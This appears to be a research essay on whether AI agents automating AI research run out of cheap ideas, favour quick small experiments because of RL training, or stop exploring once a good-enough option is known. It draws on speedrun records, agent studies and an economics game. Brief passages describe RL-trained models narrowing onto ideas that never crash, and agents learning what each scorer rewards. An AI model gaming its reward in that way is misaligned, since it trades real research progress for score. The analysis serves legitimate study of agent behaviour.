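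Starting the project in year 2 is better still. A laboratory that does this never falls behind the one that started at once, and it spends all its available money until the ideas run out. It tests only cheap ideas for the first year, then keeps enough of them in reserve to continue testing while the project runs.

Without the yearly limit, the laboratory could finish the project in a single year. Testing cheap ideas first would then give totals of 50, 100, 100, 150 and 200, while doing the project first would give 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200. Testing cheap ideas first never puts the laboratory behind, so the order does no harm in itself. The loss in the table comes from starting a slow project too late, and the much larger loss in its last row comes from never switching.

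This conclusion depends on the new ideas being no better than the old. If each idea the project opened up brought a gain of 3, doing the project first would give total gains of 0, 150, 300, 350 and 400 even without the yearly limit, compared with 50, 100, 100, 250 and 400 for cheap-first. A laboratory that expected this would be wrong to wait. But it would have to guess the value of 100 ideas it had not yet seen, whereas it could estimate the value of the cheap ideas from those it had already tested.

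### What a forecaster would measure

Suppose software efficiency is proportional to the total gain in the example, and a forecaster estimates r by watching the laboratory that tests cheap ideas first. During year 2, the laboratory's cumulative spending doubles from 50 to 100 and its total gain also doubles, so r is 1. In years 3 and 4, it spends another 50 units for no further gain, so r is 0. In years 5 and 6, cumulative spending rises from 150 to 250 and the total gain doubles, so r is about 1.4. Over years 2 to 6 as a whole, r is 0.86.

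A forecaster who stopped measuring in year 2 would be too optimistic about the next two years. Someone who watched the laboratory that never starts the project would be too pessimistic, and could easily conclude that the field had run out of ideas because that laboratory had run out of ideas that take little compute to test.

Real estimates of r may contain both errors. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and colleagues suggesting that pretraining efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the largest models. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.4 at small scale and 0.8 at large scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by one of the same researchers, finds a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year for models like GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. A laboratory that tested everything on small models might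 measure the lower r and give up on software research too early.

The lower figure may still be the better guide to progress with a fixed supply of chips, since the higher one comes from a period in which the largest runs kept growing. But Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers found methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs and looked for methods to use in them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help at the scale they already had. Past progress at small scale may therefore understate what a determined search could find.

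Progress can also stall while there are still good ideas that take little compute to test. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement in that process makes training only 9% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary burst like this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making finished models run faster, and less in designing new architectures. An r measured during the first tenfold improvement would badly overstate the value of the second.

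### From borrowing to inventing

The NanoGPT speedrun, the small-model training contest, provides some of the best evidence on whether ideas run out, because every record is public. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7 to that speed-up, adapted techniques a factor of 3, and newly invented ones a factor of 1.6. New inventions accounted for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

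The cost of progress rose as contributors ran out of ideas to borrow. In a later analysis, METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about $200 of labour over roughly the first 19 records, before the cost rose to the $2,500 mentioned earlier. This looks like a laboratory running out of cheap ideas, but the early ones were cheap partly because other researchers had already paid to develop them, and METR's figure leaves out that work.

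More surprisingly, the work needed for each 1% improvement then stopped rising. It stayed at about 16 hours while contributors cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half. In Jones's equation, that means a β close to zero, or almost no depletion. Contributors told METR that good ideas were becoming scarcer but that their tools and intuition had improved, and the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

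METR doubts that this stability would hold over a wider range. The evidence for it is also limited, because METR interviewed only two of the contributors about their hours and had an AI model estimate the rest from the code. But the later inventions didn't need large experiments. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said that a lack of ideas had held them back more than a lack of compute. At least for small models, when researchers ran out of borrowed ideas, they made further progress by thinking harder rather than running larger experiments.

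The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of these inventions are unlikely to work on larger models. But *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the total gains looked similar when someone applied the contest's methods to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 12 times the usual size.

### How new models refill the pool

One argument against depletion is that each new AI model can find ideas the last one missed. METR tested this by starting several models from the same speedrun record and letting each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when rechecked, while GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The older models had run out of ideas they could find, but the code could still be improved.

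A larger test shows a much bigger difference. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents had no internet access and started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best result claimed by people was 2,600. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5's best run had closed 8% of that gap and Claude Fable 5's had closed 41%. Fable 5 went on to close 82% in nearly nine days.

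Fable 5's run also shows depletion. Its first 280 steps of improvement took one day, and the next 284 took almost eight. Each model's reported run is the best of a few, and Prime Intellect warns that results varied a lot between runs.

The stronger models retested rejected changes after altering other parts of the method, and some of these changes now helped. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that had each done harm separately, and some of the pairs helped. Each improvement can therefore return a few rejected ideas to the supply of ideas that take little compute to test, but a model that rules out an idea after one failure will miss them.

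None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the changes that worked all resembled published ones. In this test, the agents were mostly catching up with people. Agents had gone further in an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), in which two of them made about 10,000 runs and beat the human record of 2,990 steps by reaching 2,930. The later claim of 2,600 steps shows that many improvements remained.

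Better models can keep refilling the pool of ideas only if each generation finds enough of them to build a better one. In a version of Cunningham and Shetty's apple model, agents grow taller by eating the apples they pick. Suppose each apple adds a centimetre to the next generation's reach, and apples stay equally dense at greater heights. If a generation that reaches 10 centimetres higher than the last finds 12 new apples, the next gains 12 centimetres and the one after gains 14.4. If it finds only 8, the next gains 8 centimetres, the one after gains 6.4, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero. Nobody has measured the equivalent density of ideas in AI research.

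A better model refills the pool only where a lack of skill was the obstacle. Large experiments can also refill it by opening up a new line of research, as the project does in the two-pool example. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence that progress has sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models. DeepSeek's first attempts at reasoning training failed on small models, so a lab that tested only small models might have missed this line of research.

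### When efficiency pays for the large experiment

The other reply is that testing ideas that need little compute can reduce the compute needed for larger ones. If the first 100 ideas in the two-pool example made experiments twice as efficient, the project would need 25 units instead of 50. The laboratory could then finish it in year 3, even with the yearly limit. Cheap-first would give 50, 100, 100, 150 and 200, never falling behind the laboratory that started the project at once.

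The speedrun shows how large such savings can be. Training a model to the contest's standard took 45 minutes in May 2024 and less than two minutes by April 2026 on the same eight chips, so a laboratory could now run more than 20 such tests in the time one used to take. But the saving applies to training a model of fixed quality, not to near-frontier experiments, which grow along with the latest models.

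The same distinction affects Ho and Whitfill's correction, which holds compute fixed. With their figures for language models, progress would accelerate if each doubling of efficiency let a laboratory run at least 23% more useful experiments. If each doubling halved the compute needed for every test of a given quality, the laboratory could run 100% more, and the effective r would return to 1.89. If experiments were informative only when they used a fixed share of the laboratory's chips, it could run no more than before, and r would stay at 0.63.

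## Whether training gives AI agents a taste for short projects

AI agents might run small experiments even in a laboratory with enough chips for every large one. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, and quick research tasks are much easier to reward than slow ones. Although agents have no careers to protect, this training could give them a habit of choosing quick tests.

### Why the training tasks are short

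In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A research task suits this method if each attempt is quick, needs little compute and produces a result that a program can score.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* trained a model with 30 billion parameters to propose improvements to the training of a much smaller language model. In each of 68 rounds, the model proposed 128 ideas, and other software turned each idea into code and tested it for 25 minutes on eight chips. That makes about 8,700 tests and at most 29,000 chip-hours, which would cost $58,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If every idea had needed the $17,000 larger trial, the tests would have cost about $150 million. With near-frontier experiments, they would have cost about $120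 billion, and the 68 rounds would have taken more than five years.

Long tasks also give a model less to learn from. *TrajEvolve* (2026), which presents a way of reusing failed attempts, notes that models rarely succeed by chance in complex environments. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With groups of eight, this happens in about 6% of groups if the model succeeds 30% of the time, and in about 92% if it succeeds 1% of the time.

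Developers therefore have good reason to train on the quick parts of research. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* lists several parts for which developers can easily generate many scored examples, such as turning instructions into code, checking for bugs and watching experiments for anomalies. Training models to choose ideas also tends to use short tasks. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model that suggests ideas to a coding agent, then tested the pair on data-science competitions, each limited to one hour.

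Slow experiments could still supply rewards if a laboratory stored the results of its past large runs, so that an agent in training could get the result of one in a second. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) suggests another substitute for running experiments, a model that predicts how well an idea would do. But the stored results would cover only large experiments that someone had already run, and a predictor trained mainly on small experiments may misjudge large ones.

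### Late results and early choices

Many forms of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 10 steps away keeps about 90% of its value and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%. A 500-step project would then rank below a 10-step one, even if its result were a hundred times as valuable.

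This depends heavily on what counts as a step. An agent may need only two actions to start a month-long training run and read the result, so a discount for each action would barely reduce the result's value, while a discount for each hour would remove almost all of it. Developers often train language models with no discount, giving one score to the whole attempt. A time limit can still penalize long projects much as a discount would, because a project unfinished at the cutoff usually earns nothing.

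Even without a discount or a limit, it is hard to tell which early choices led to a good result. Suppose the decision to run a large experiment adds one point to the final score, and each later decision moves the score up or down by one point at random. The random part has a standard deviation of about 3 points after 10 later decisions and about 32 points after 1,000. The number of attempts needed to detect the one-point benefit grows with the square of this standard deviation, so the longer project needs 100 times as many. If each attempt also takes 100 times as long, learning that the early decision was good takes 10,000 times as much work.

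Agents that learn slowly about long projects may remain bad at them, which is different from preferring to avoid them. Suppose a laboratory can spend some compute on small tests worth 100 in total, or on a large experiment worth 300 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent that fails at four large experiments in five can expect only 60 from this one, so it should choose the small tests. If a reliable engineer offers to run the large experiment, the agent should choose that instead, whereas an agent that prefers short projects would still choose the small tests.

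### How a habit could spread

Training can strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that an observer can score from the model's output,

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies that attempt's probability. If attempts with the trait tend to become more likely, the trait spreads, whether or not it caused the higher scores.

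Suppose an agent initially chooses a quick test half the time. Attempts with quick tests get an average reward of 0.6 and attempts with slow ones get 0.4, perhaps because slow tests more often hit the time limit. If each update scales an attempt's probability in proportion to its reward, ω is initially 1.2 for quick tests and 0.8 for slow ones, and the covariance is 0.1. The share of quick tests rises to 60% after one update, 69% after two and 88% after five.

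Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a suggested answer, and the model earned a reward only for being correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. By analogy, an agent that usually did well with quick tests in training might keep using them where they work badly.

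But selection can only favour a trait if some answers show it more than others. In another of their experiments, a trait that no possible answer showed could not spread, however strongly it would have correlated with reward. If every training task has a five-minute limit, the agent never chooses between a quick test and a slow one, and the equation gives no reason to expect its preference to change. It might still keep running quick tests after training because it has never done anything else, but in that case practice with slow ones could be enough to change the habit.

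A preference for quick tests should spread most easily if quick tests are rewarded in nearly all the training tasks. If slow tests are rewarded in some of them, an agent may instead learn to work out what each scorer rewards, and its choices would then depend on how the laboratory scores its work. A toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes this kind of reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to check whether a preference for quick tests spreads in this way.

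### Simple ideas that never crash

The clearest evidence that reward can narrow research comes from the training run with 8,700 tests. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas in a round either swapped one method of keeping numbers in range for another or averaged a model's weights over the course of training. By the end, 119 of the 128 did. The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. The model also spent less and less time thinking before it proposed an idea.

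This is easy to understand given the reward, which was 1 divided by the small model's error, or zero if the code failed to run. The unmodified training method had an error of 3.255, for a reward of 0.307. In a separate search, Claude Opus 4.5 found a much better method with an error of 3.141, for a reward of 0.318. A crash therefore lowered the reward about 27 times as much as a discovery of this size raised it. An idea as good as Claude's would have had a lower average reward than the unmodified method if its code crashed more than about 4% of the time.

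*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* reports that ideas produced with longer thinking more often failed to run. The researchers briefly tried rewarding longer thinking and penalising similar ideas, without clear gains. They could also have rewarded the best idea in each batch instead of the average one, so that a few crashes would matter less.

However, the two favourite ideas took as much compute to test as the others, because every test had the same 25 minutes on the same eight chips. The model learned to prefer ideas that were easy to code rather than quick to test. If the tests had varied in length and longer ones had crashed more often, the same scoring would probably have favoured short tests as well.

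### Karpathy's five-minute limit

Autoresearch, the program Andrej Karpathy used to try 700 changes in two days, shows how a time limit on tests can have the same effect as a preference for short projects. An AI agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the result improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old script. It can run about twelve tests an hour, or a hundred overnight. adlrocha points out in *Auto-research* that the five-minute limit is a design choice.

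A change to a training script might slow learning at first but let the model eventually reach a lower error. For example, the error after t minutes could be 0.80 + 0.40/√t with the old script and 0.78 + 0.46/√t with the new one.

| Length of run | Old script | New script | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.979 | 0.986 | Reject |
| 9 minutes | 0.933 | 0.933 | Tie |
| 1 hour | 0.852 | 0.839 | Keep |
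| 8 hours | 0.818 | 0.801 | Keep |

Autoresearch would reject this change every time. A larger model could fail for the same reason, since each training step takes longer and the model sees less text in five minutes. The result would be the same whether the change came from a person with a strong taste for long projects or from a program that edited the script at random.

The agent's preferences could still affect which changes it tries, but the laboratory would need longer tests, rather than different preferences, to rescue the good idea. In an eight-hour night, the laboratory could run 96 five-minute tests. If it gave up a quarter of them, it would have time for two one-hour runs, one with the best script so far and one with a change that was narrowly rejected, and could check that one change.

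Karpathy found that the 20 or so changes that passed the five-minute tests also helped a model with twice as many layers. This is good evidence that such short tests can find real improvements, but it isn't evidence about the roughly 680 changes that failed.

If developers used a program like this to train an agent, the agent could come to prefer ideas that suit short tests. An agent rewarded for each change that passed a five-minute test would learn to propose changes that show a benefit within five minutes. It might keep proposing them in a laboratory that allowed a week for each test.

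### Ideas that nobody has tested yet

If training has given agents a narrow outlook, their ideas might be less varied even before anyone mentions a budget. Tang and Yang measured how far apart ideas on the same research area were, using software that places texts with similar meanings close together. The average distance was 0.554 for AI-generated ideas and 0.599 for human papers, so the agents' ideas were about 7.5% less spread out.

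About 90% of the agents' ideas used a method absent from the five papers they started from, but only 10.5% asked a new research question. One might expect this from models trained on tasks where somebody else set the question. But the instructions gave the agents those five papers to build on, which could produce the same result without any special training.

The differences between models also suggest that reinforcement learning is an incomplete explanation. The ideas of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model released before the first reasoning models, fell short of the human papers by 0.054. The gap was only 0.027 for Qwen3-35B-A3B, a much newer model, and was largest for GPT-5.4, at 0.067. If training on quick, scored tasks were the main cause, the oldest model should probably have had the smallest gap.

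Agents that explore a narrower range of ideas seem to get worse results. According to *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Audran-Reiss and colleagues at Meta found in 2025 that agents with more diverse ideas tend to perform better on MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions. *FML-bench* (2025) found a similar link when it compared different agent programs running the same language model. When it compared different models in the same program, diversity mattered less than skills such as reasoning and coding. The link could therefore arise partly because better-designed programs also happen to explore more.

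Training can also widen the range of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write research proposals. A measure of how evenly its proposals covered seven styles of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943. The measure was 0.099 lower without a step that swapped in unexpected actions early on. So reinforcement learning does not always produce the collapse onto two ideas described above, at least when the reward does not depend on code that runs.

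Diversity is a poor proxy for project size, though, since an agent could propose a hundred very different ideas that all take five minutes to test.

### Small tests on a well-defined problem

Anthropic's nine copies of Claude, which beat human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, used small models throughout. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they chose a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion partly to keep each training run under two hours. The people who set the problem had therefore decided the size of the experiments before the agents started.

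Within those limits, the agents proposed ideas that Wen and colleagues sorted into eleven families of methods. When all nine agents started with the same open instructions, their ideas quickly crowded into a few families, such as having a model learn from its own answers. When each agent started with a different, vague direction, their ideas stayed spread out, and the agents improved faster and reached a higher final score. All these ideas used the same small models, so the compute they needed is unlikely to explain the crowding. A laboratory could apparently prevent much of it by giving each agent a different direction in a sentence of instructions.

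When the agents could organise their own work, they first ran quick experiments to check an assumption and went on to full training only if it held. An earlier version of the system had made them follow fixed steps from proposal to full training, which rushed them into compute-heavy runs before they had checked their assumptions. Testing assumptions first looks like good practice, and the agents' willingness to move on to full training is evidence against a simple preference for small tests.

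The small models also had drawbacks. Methods that used reinforcement learning or learning from examples in the prompt mostly failed on them, though Wen and colleagues think these methods might work on more capable models. One of the successful methods gained half a point when tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, which is too little to distinguish from noise. An agent that had only the small models could not have discovered either problem, whatever its preferences.

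### Six days and money to spare

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of what agents do with ample resources. It took the main questions from two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper. It had $3,000 for its own model use and a separate allowance of chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers and clearly rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

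The agents proposed good hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours. Both agents could check their budgets at any time and had instructions to use them. Scarce compute can't explain why they stopped so early, since both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

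Several details suggest that the agents' behaviour reflects poor judgement rather than a preference for short projects. Both agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, which is an odd choice for an agent seeking quick success. Both could manage larger experiments, and the first agent later repeated a negative finding on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Near the end, it spent nine hours on three chips testing a new method. It was willing to run larger tests, but it ran them after it had abandoned its best ideas.

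Kirgis and colleagues think the agents had little sense of how much they could do in an hour, perhaps because they had learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly. The researchers disagree about whether to call the wider failure a lack of creativity, shortsightedness or an inability to abandon an approach. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed differently. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, and began to scale up a promising one only when most of the money was gone. A reluctance to spend can't explain both outcomes, though both agents put off their larger tests for too long.

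This evidence comes from only two questions and three main runs, and newer models may do better. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, but the unspent budgets don't depend on the graders' opinions. Those budgets suggest that giving agents more chips won't by itself lead them to run experiments large enough to answer their questions.

### How to measure the preference directly

No published study appears to measure whether agents prefer short projects when longer ones are worth more. The closest is *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026), which asks models to pick between the direction that researchers chose next and a plausible alternative. One question is about the run that collapsed onto two ideas. The researchers chose to improve the software that carries out complex ideas. GPT-OSS 120B picked that direction, and Claude Opus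 4.5 picked the alternative. This kind of test measures whether a model agrees with researchers, who may be biased themselves, and doesn't establish which choice is better.

A direct test would offer an agent options whose compute requirements and values the experimenters know. Suppose the agent has 1,000 chip-hours and must maximise its total gain. It can run small tests that take one chip-hour and gain 1 point each, or large ones that take 100 chip-hours and gain a stated number of points each. An unbiased agent would switch to large tests once they gained more than 100 points each. An agent that switched only at 150 points would by definition have streetlight bias, because it would require 50% more gain than the difference in compute justifies.

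The gains should be certain, because a cautious agent might otherwise choose many small tests just to spread its risk. There should be enough small tests to use up the whole budget. All the tests should also fit comfortably before the deadline, because otherwise it would be sensible to prefer quick ones. To distinguish a preference for small tests from a preference for quick ones, the experimenters could offer the same gain from 100 chips for one hour or from one chip for 100 hours. Both use 100 chip-hours, so an agent that consistently picked the first would be showing a preference for finishing sooner rather than for using less compute.

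To separate preference from skill, researchers should give the agent the same choices twice. In one version a reliable program carries out whatever the agent picks, and in the other the agent has to do the work itself.

| Switches when a program does the work | Switches when the agent does the work | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 100 points | No bias |
| 100 points | 150 points | Lack of skill, or of confidence |
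| 150 points | 150 points | Preference for small tests |
| 150 points | 225 points | Both |

Stating the gains makes the test easy to interpret but also easy to pass, since a capable model can do the division. A harder version would describe real research ideas without stating their gains, so the agent would have to judge which ones deserved a large test. Because this version would use stored results from experiments that a laboratory had already run at both sizes, each choice would take only the agent's own running time. About 200 independent choices would usually be enough to detect an agent that picked the small option 60% of the time when the two were equally good.

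To find out whether training causes the preference, researchers could train one copy of a model only on tasks that reward quick tests, and another copy on a mixture in which slow tests sometimes earn more. They could use stored results to limit the compute the slow tests need. If the first copy then switched to the slow option only at 150 points and the second switched at 100, the training tasks would be the cause, and changing the mixture would be a fairly inexpensive remedy.

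## Whether a known good option stops the search for a better one

Agents that don't prefer short projects might still stop searching once one of them finds something good enough. Economists have studied this problem in groups of people, where each person can leave the risky search to others. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show with a mathematical model that even rational people can explore too little. They then look for the same behaviour in a laboratory game and in four decades of genetics research.

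Their streetlight effect means crowding onto an option because its value is already known. It differs from streetlight bias, which concerns the resources needed to test an option.

### Five projects, two rounds

In the game, each player picks one project in each of two rounds. Every project has a low, medium or high value. The players know how common each value is, but not which project has which. They choose in turn and can see what the others have chosen. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that anyone picked. Players who pick the same project each receive its full value.

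Suppose there are five players and five projects, and each project has a 60% chance of being worth 0, a 20% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. An unknown project is worth 3 on average. With no other information, the players lose nothing by picking different projects in the first round, so they do. They then know all five values before the second round. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 10, a 25% chance that the best is worth 5, and an 8% chance that all are worthless. In the second round everyone picks the best project, which is worth 7.97 on average. Each player's expected total over both rounds is 3 + 7.97 = 10.97.

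Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one particular project is worth 5. A player who tries an unknown project in the first round gives up 5 for an average of 3, a loss of 2. The player also has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10, which would add 5 in the second round, but that is an average gain of only 1. Taking the 5 is therefore the better choice in both rounds. Each player earns 10 in total, and nobody finds a project worth 10, even if there are several.

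The fall from 67% to zero slightly overstates the damage, because the known project can't be a 10. But if the players had tried all four other projects, they would have had a 59% chance of finding a 10 and would have earned 11.35 each on average.

Players don't explore, because the one who does bears the whole cost and shares the benefit. Trying one unknown project costs that player 2 and brings all five players an average of 1 each, so the group gains 3 overall while the explorer loses 1. Each player therefore does better by relying on other people's experiments, which is called free-riding. With 50 players, the same test would bring the group 50 but the explorer still only 1.

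Hoelzemann and colleagues give two conditions for information to do harm. Write L, M and H for the three values, l, m and h for their chances, and A for the number of projects. The known medium project must be good enough that no single player wants to explore:

M > (lL + 2hH) / (2 − l − 2m)

It must also be poor enough that the group would have earned more with no information:

M < [(l + l^A)L + (h + 1 − (1 − h)^A)H] / [2 − (1 − h)^A + l^A − m]

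In the example, M has to lie between 4 and about 5.63. If the known project were worth 3, players would explore for their own benefit. If it were worth 6, taking it twice would yield 12, more than they could expect without information.

The high value must also be neither too rare nor too common. If the chance of a 10 were only 5%, looking for one would not be worthwhile even for the group. If it were 40%, an unknown project would be worth 5 on average, and everyone would explore.

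A longer game would weaken the trap. With four rounds, a lone explorer would give up 2 once and expect an extra 1 in each of the next three rounds, but each player would still prefer somebody else to explore first. In the game that *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019) analyses, players experiment the same amount or less when there are more people to learn from. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (2019) studies how players can sometimes avoid this.

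### Rubies and diamonds

Hoelzemann and colleagues ran the two-round game online with groups of five, mostly students in Vienna. Players chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond, with the same chances as in the example. A ruby was worth 6 or 7 and a diamond 11 to 12. In the main version, 120 people played 480 games between them.

Showing players a mountain with a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5% compared with showing them nothing. In games that contained a diamond, groups shown nothing always found one, while groups that knew of a ruby found one only 46% of the time. The drop was 56 percentage points after adjusting for differences between sessions. Showing a topaz made no clear difference.

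The timing matters as much as the total. Groups that knew of a ruby earned €4.84 more in the first round and €7.97 less in the second. People worry that automated research will also start fast and then slow down, but in this experiment every mountain cost the same to explore.

The effect was weaker than the model predicts. Groups that knew of a ruby should have explored no other mountains, but they explored 45% of them. Some players may have explored out of curiosity, generosity or a taste for gambling. Attitudes to risk certainly mattered, since the most cautious quarter of players were 13 percentage points less likely than the rest to pass up the ruby in the first round. Caution could therefore explain some of the reluctance to explore that the model attributes to free-riding. Paying every player an equal share of the group's earnings would remove the reason to free-ride, so any remaining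 reluctance would have another cause.

The researchers also tried versions in which players competed for the gems. If only the first three players to pick a project get paid, the other two have to look elsewhere, which in the example would give them a 36% chance of finding a 10. In the laboratory, knowing about a ruby no longer lowered earnings under this rule. It still reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 percentage points, though the evidence for this was weak. When only the first player to pick a project got paid, everyone spread out and knowing about the ruby did no harm.

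### Genes that were easy to study

For evidence from real research, Hoelzemann and colleagues studied the search for genes that cause disease. One of their examples is Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder. A 1982 study linked it moderately to a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates, and researchers identified the true cause, ABCA1, only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found only weak links, and researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

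The full study covers research from 1980 to 2019. It uses a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. The study counts the top 10% of scores as breakthroughs and the next 30% as medium. The researchers compared diseases whose best gene before 2000 had a medium score with diseases that had only low-scoring genes by then.

The paper's introduction describes 3,864 diseases and reports that an early medium gene made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years on average. The main estimates, based on 4,760 diseases, are smaller, at 10.5 percentage points and 1.7 years. The larger figures match an analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 papers.

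Neither comparison proves that the early discovery caused the delay. Some diseases may have no strong genetic cause, and for those, scientists would find only medium genes however widely they searched. To address this, the researchers looked for an instrument, something that influences which genes scientists study early but has no other effect on whether they make a breakthrough.

The team chose laboratory mice because scientists can study a human gene more cheaply if mice have a version of it. Such genes appear in the literature about 2.6 years earlier than others. For each disease, the team took the candidate genes with a mouse version and calculated what share of them had medium scores. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Where it is higher, researchers who start with these genes are more likely to find a medium-scoring one first.

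With this method, an early medium gene lowers the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by 16 years. These figures are much larger than the other estimates partly because the comparison group now includes diseases that had a breakthrough before 2000.

The instrument's central assumption is also doubtful. If most of a disease's mouse-related genes are medium, fewer can be breakthroughs, so the share of medium genes may affect the outcome directly. The scores, which run from 0 to 1, partly reflect what people chose to study, because evidence from mice or rats adds 0.2 and a large number of papers adds up to 0.1. The instrument supports the direction of the effect but does not reliably measure its size.

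The effect on breakthroughs also depends on how "early research" and "breakthrough" are defined. It shrinks to about 2 percentage points and is not statistically significant if early research ends in 1995 instead of 2000, or if only the top 5% of scores count as breakthroughs. Among diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019, the delay is 0.7 years, which is also not statistically significant.

The fall in exploration is more reliable. After researchers found a first medium gene for a disease, the number of new genes per paper dropped by about 24%. It also dropped for diseases closely related to one with a known breakthrough, where researchers had more reason to expect a strong gene. Some of this drop reflects normal follow-up work on promising genes.

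The evidence that competition helps is mixed. For diseases with few research teams, an early medium gene lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 percentage points. For diseases with many teams, the estimated drop was 4 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an equally large drop. The estimated delays were almost identical, at 2.5 years with few teams and 2.3 years with many.

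### From mice to small models

In the two-round game, all projects cost the same to try, so it can't show whether cheap tests displace expensive ones. In AI research, the known option may be the expensive one. A laboratory that uses all its chips to train a larger version of a proven model is doing the equivalent of taking the known 5 in the game, while one that spends two dollars testing a strange idea is exploring.

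The mouse genes suggest how the two problems could be connected. Convenience influenced which genes researchers studied first, and they then seem to have kept studying the medium ones they found. Small AI experiments could have a similar effect. Agents might start with a method because it is quick to test, find that it saves 5%, and spend months refining it. Meanwhile, nobody would start the large experiment that would find something better, because each agent would free-ride by leaving it to the others.

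However, the value of a project in the game is fixed, whereas a training method can improve as people work on it, and a follow-up experiment may uncover a new idea. Agents that stay with a known method may therefore still make discoveries, so the model probably exaggerates the harm of staying with one.

### One laboratory, many agents

A laboratory that directs all its agents can count everyone's benefit when it decides what to test. In the example with one known 5, the total for all five players depends on how many unknown projects they try in the first round:

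| Unknown projects tried | Chance of finding a 10 | Average total for the group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 20% | 53 |
| 2 | 36% | 55 |
| 3 | 49% | 56.2 |
| 4 | 59% | 56.8 |

Players acting separately try none, but a director would have them try all four. If each test also used compute worth 1.5, the director would have them try only two. Scarce compute would then be a good reason to explore less, whereas free-riding prevents even the tests that are worth running.

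If a laboratory owns all the agents but rewards each one for its own results, each has the same reason to take the known 5 as a separate player would. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to reward the agents for the group's total or assign the risky tests itself. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest studying how control within organisations might coordinate search in this way. They also point out that some companies keep early results from spreading internally so that other teams don't all pursue the same ideas.

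Experiments with teams of agents give conflicting evidence on whether sharing results does harm. Wen and colleagues studied nine copies of Claude that could read one another's findings. The copies converged on similar ideas unless each had a different starting point.

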